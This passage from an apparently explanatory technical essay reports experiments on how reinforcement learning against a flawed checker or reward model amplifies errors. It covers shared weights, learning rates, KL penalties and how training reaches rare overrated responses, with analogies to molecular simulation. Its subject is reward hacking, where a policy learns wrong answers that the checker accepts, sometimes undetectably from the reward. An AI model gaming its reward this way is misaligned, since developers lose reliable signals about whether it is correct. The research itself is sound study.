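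One experiment tested whether sharing weights was the cause by giving each prompt its own copy of the same transformer, starting from the same weights. Each doubling of the number of prompts that shared a wrong answer then raised the wrong share by only 0.002, which was indistinguishable from zero, compared with 0.021 for one shared network under matched conditions. When all prompts accepted the same answer, the copies still lowered the wrong share by 0.090 and were right 95.9% of the time.

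The rise to an average of 0.160 in the shared network is less certain than the trend. The median of the ten runs is 0.11, which is below the starting value. Nine runs ended between 0.02 and 0.22, and the tenth ended at 0.56. Without the tenth, the average would be 0.114. Other settings gave a much clearer rise, and the table shows the change in the wrong share for several of them. Adam is an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, while SGD follows the plain gradient.

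| Training method | Learning rate | Change when one prompt accepts the answer | Change when all prompts accept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 0.0003 | −0.103 | −0.051 |
| Adam | 0.001 | −0.102 | +0.028 |
| Adam | 0.003 | −0.098 | +0.600 |
| Adam | 0.01 | +0.210 | +0.869 |
| GRPO with 8 samples per prompt | 0.001 | −0.098 | +0.623 |
| SGD | 0.3 | −0.077 | +0.867 |

The main results use Adam with a learning rate of 0.001 or close to it, because Li and colleagues chose the smallest rate that nearly maximised the checker's reward. At 0.003 the checker's reward was just as high, but all ten runs amplified the universal error, so a developer could not have used the reward to tell which runs had gone wrong. At 0.01 even the error accepted by a single prompt grew. Sharing an error across prompts made its exploitation worse at every learning rate at which training converged, but whether the error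 grew or shrank overall depended on the learning rate.

How often the base model gave each wrong answer on different prompts also mattered. In the main experiment, it gave each wrong answer mostly on prompts where the checker accepted it, so training had little of that answer to suppress on prompts where the checker rejected it. In a second experiment, the model gave one wrong answer about equally often on all prompts, and only the checker's rules changed. The shared network suppressed that answer much more than separate policies did, even when the checker accepted it on half the prompts.

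A KL penalty removed both the good and bad effects of the training path. When each wrong answer was accepted by one prompt, raising β to 0.3 returned the wrong share to its starting value and reduced accuracy from 0.978 to 0.821. In this case, the Boltzmann optimum was worse than the point that unpenalised training reached.

Li and colleagues found that repairing a checker improved accuracy more when the repair removed an error common to all prompts than when it removed scattered errors. They started from a model with both kinds of error and compared two repairs that removed the same number of wrong acceptances. Accuracy was 0.987 after removing the common error and 0.909 after removing the scattered ones. At the higher learning rate of 0.003, the gap grew from 8 to 38 percentage points.

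The experiment is limited by its tiny network, its two-digit answers, and its use of errors that the researchers planted in the model beforehand. They suggest the mechanism may explain why earlier studies of larger models disagree about whether training amplifies errors in a checker, but they have not tested it on those models.

Thermal sampling has no counterpart to this effect. A learned potential can repeat one error wherever the same local arrangement of atoms occurs, as with the overly wide angle in water molecules. But the fit determines that error before the simulation starts, and a molecule that enters an arrangement with an erroneously low energy does not lower that energy further for the others.

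### How training finds rare errors

A response that never appears in a batch has no effect on training, however high its proxy reward. The training run of Cheng and colleagues had 200 steps with 512 prompts and 16 responses per prompt, or about 1.6 million responses. If the probability of an overrated response stays at one in a billion throughout training, a run of this size has a 0.16% chance of producing it. Similarly, a short molecular simulation misses a remote hole in the learned potential because it is unlikely to reach it.

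Even an error that appears can stay rare for a long time. In the three-response example, only B has any gold reward, and the overrated C starts at 1%. The table compares the gold reward under the natural and ordinary gradients, using exact averages and no penalty.

| Training time | Gold reward, natural gradient | Gold reward, ordinary gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
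| 12 | 0.0002 | 0.93 |
| 150 | 0 | 0.99 |
| 400 | 0 | 0.01 |

C overtakes B at time 3.4 under the natural gradient, but only at about time 300 under the ordinary gradient. In the ordinary gradient, the factor π(y) makes the updates to C tiny at first, so B takes over and C shrinks to 0.4%. Once A has almost disappeared, C is the only response that scores well above average, and it slowly grows until it displaces B. The gold reward stays above 0.9 from about time 10 to time 290, then collapses. A developer who stopped training anywhere in that period would get a much better policy than any tilted distribution, whose gold reward is at most 0.63.

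Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data* that, when training on fresh samples, such a plateau can last for a number of steps at least proportional to 1/x^(K−1), where K is the number of possible responses and x is the small initial probability of the one with the highest reward. With three responses, making the best one ten times rarer at the start makes the plateau about a hundred times longer.

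Reusing old samples shortens the wait. In the method the paper analyses, the policy takes many steps on responses from an earlier version of itself, weighted by reward. If it fits those weighted samples fully, each round multiplies the odds between two responses by the ratio of their rewards, whatever their current probabilities. The method needs positive rewards, so we add one to each proxy reward in the example, which makes them 1, 2 and 3. Every round then multiplies the odds of C over B by 3/2, and C overtakes B in the ninth round. With a suitable number of steps per round, the wait grows only as (1/x) · log(1/x). The paper presents this as an advantage, and it is one if the rare response is excellent, but if the response is merely overrated, the damage happens sooner.

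A policy that changes during training can also reach errors that the reference policy would practically never produce, as long as the reward rises at each step on the way. Suppose an overrated response combines four stylistic habits, each appearing independently in 1% of the reference policy's responses. All four appear together once in 100 million responses, so a run of 1.6 million responses has a 1.6% chance of including the combination if the policy doesn't change. But if the reward model adds a point for each habit, training can reinforce them separately, since about 15% of groups of 16 responses initially contain any given habit. Under the natural gradient, each habit reaches 50% at time 4.6, when one response in 16 has all four. By time 7, 71% of responses have all four.

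If the reward model gives the same four points only for the complete combination, the tilted distribution at the equivalent β barely changes, and at time 4.6 the combination makes up about half of all responses. Training on samples would almost certainly never produce it. The equilibrium depends only on the reward and the reference probability of the final response, while sampled training also depends on how intermediate responses are rewarded.

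A molecular simulation also finds a hole in the learned potential more easily if the path to it leads downhill, but it keeps no progress between attempts. Atoms that get halfway and fall back are no more likely to reach the hole on the next attempt, while a policy that has learned two of the four habits keeps them when it samples its next responses. Metadynamics is closer to training because it keeps a record of where the atoms have been, but it uses that record to push them away from those places, whereas a policy gradient makes high-scoring responses more likely.

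An intermediate step that scores below average acts as a barrier, and training makes that step rarer. *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation* makes this point when it criticises such updates for penalising exploration. Thermal kicks eventually carry atoms over a barrier, at a rate set by the temperature, but a policy can cross only if it happens to sample a response on the far side before training makes such responses too rare.

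In Cheng and colleagues' comparison of a large model before and after training, 12.7% of the trained model's responses used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16 responses to the same question. On one programming problem, all 16 base responses compared pairs of positions directly, while 11 of the 16 trained responses used binary search. The base model may well have been able to produce these strategies already, since 16 samples miss a strategy with a probability of 5% about 44% of the time. Although the new strategies were not errors, 16 samples would be just as likely to miss an equally rare flaw that training later makes common.
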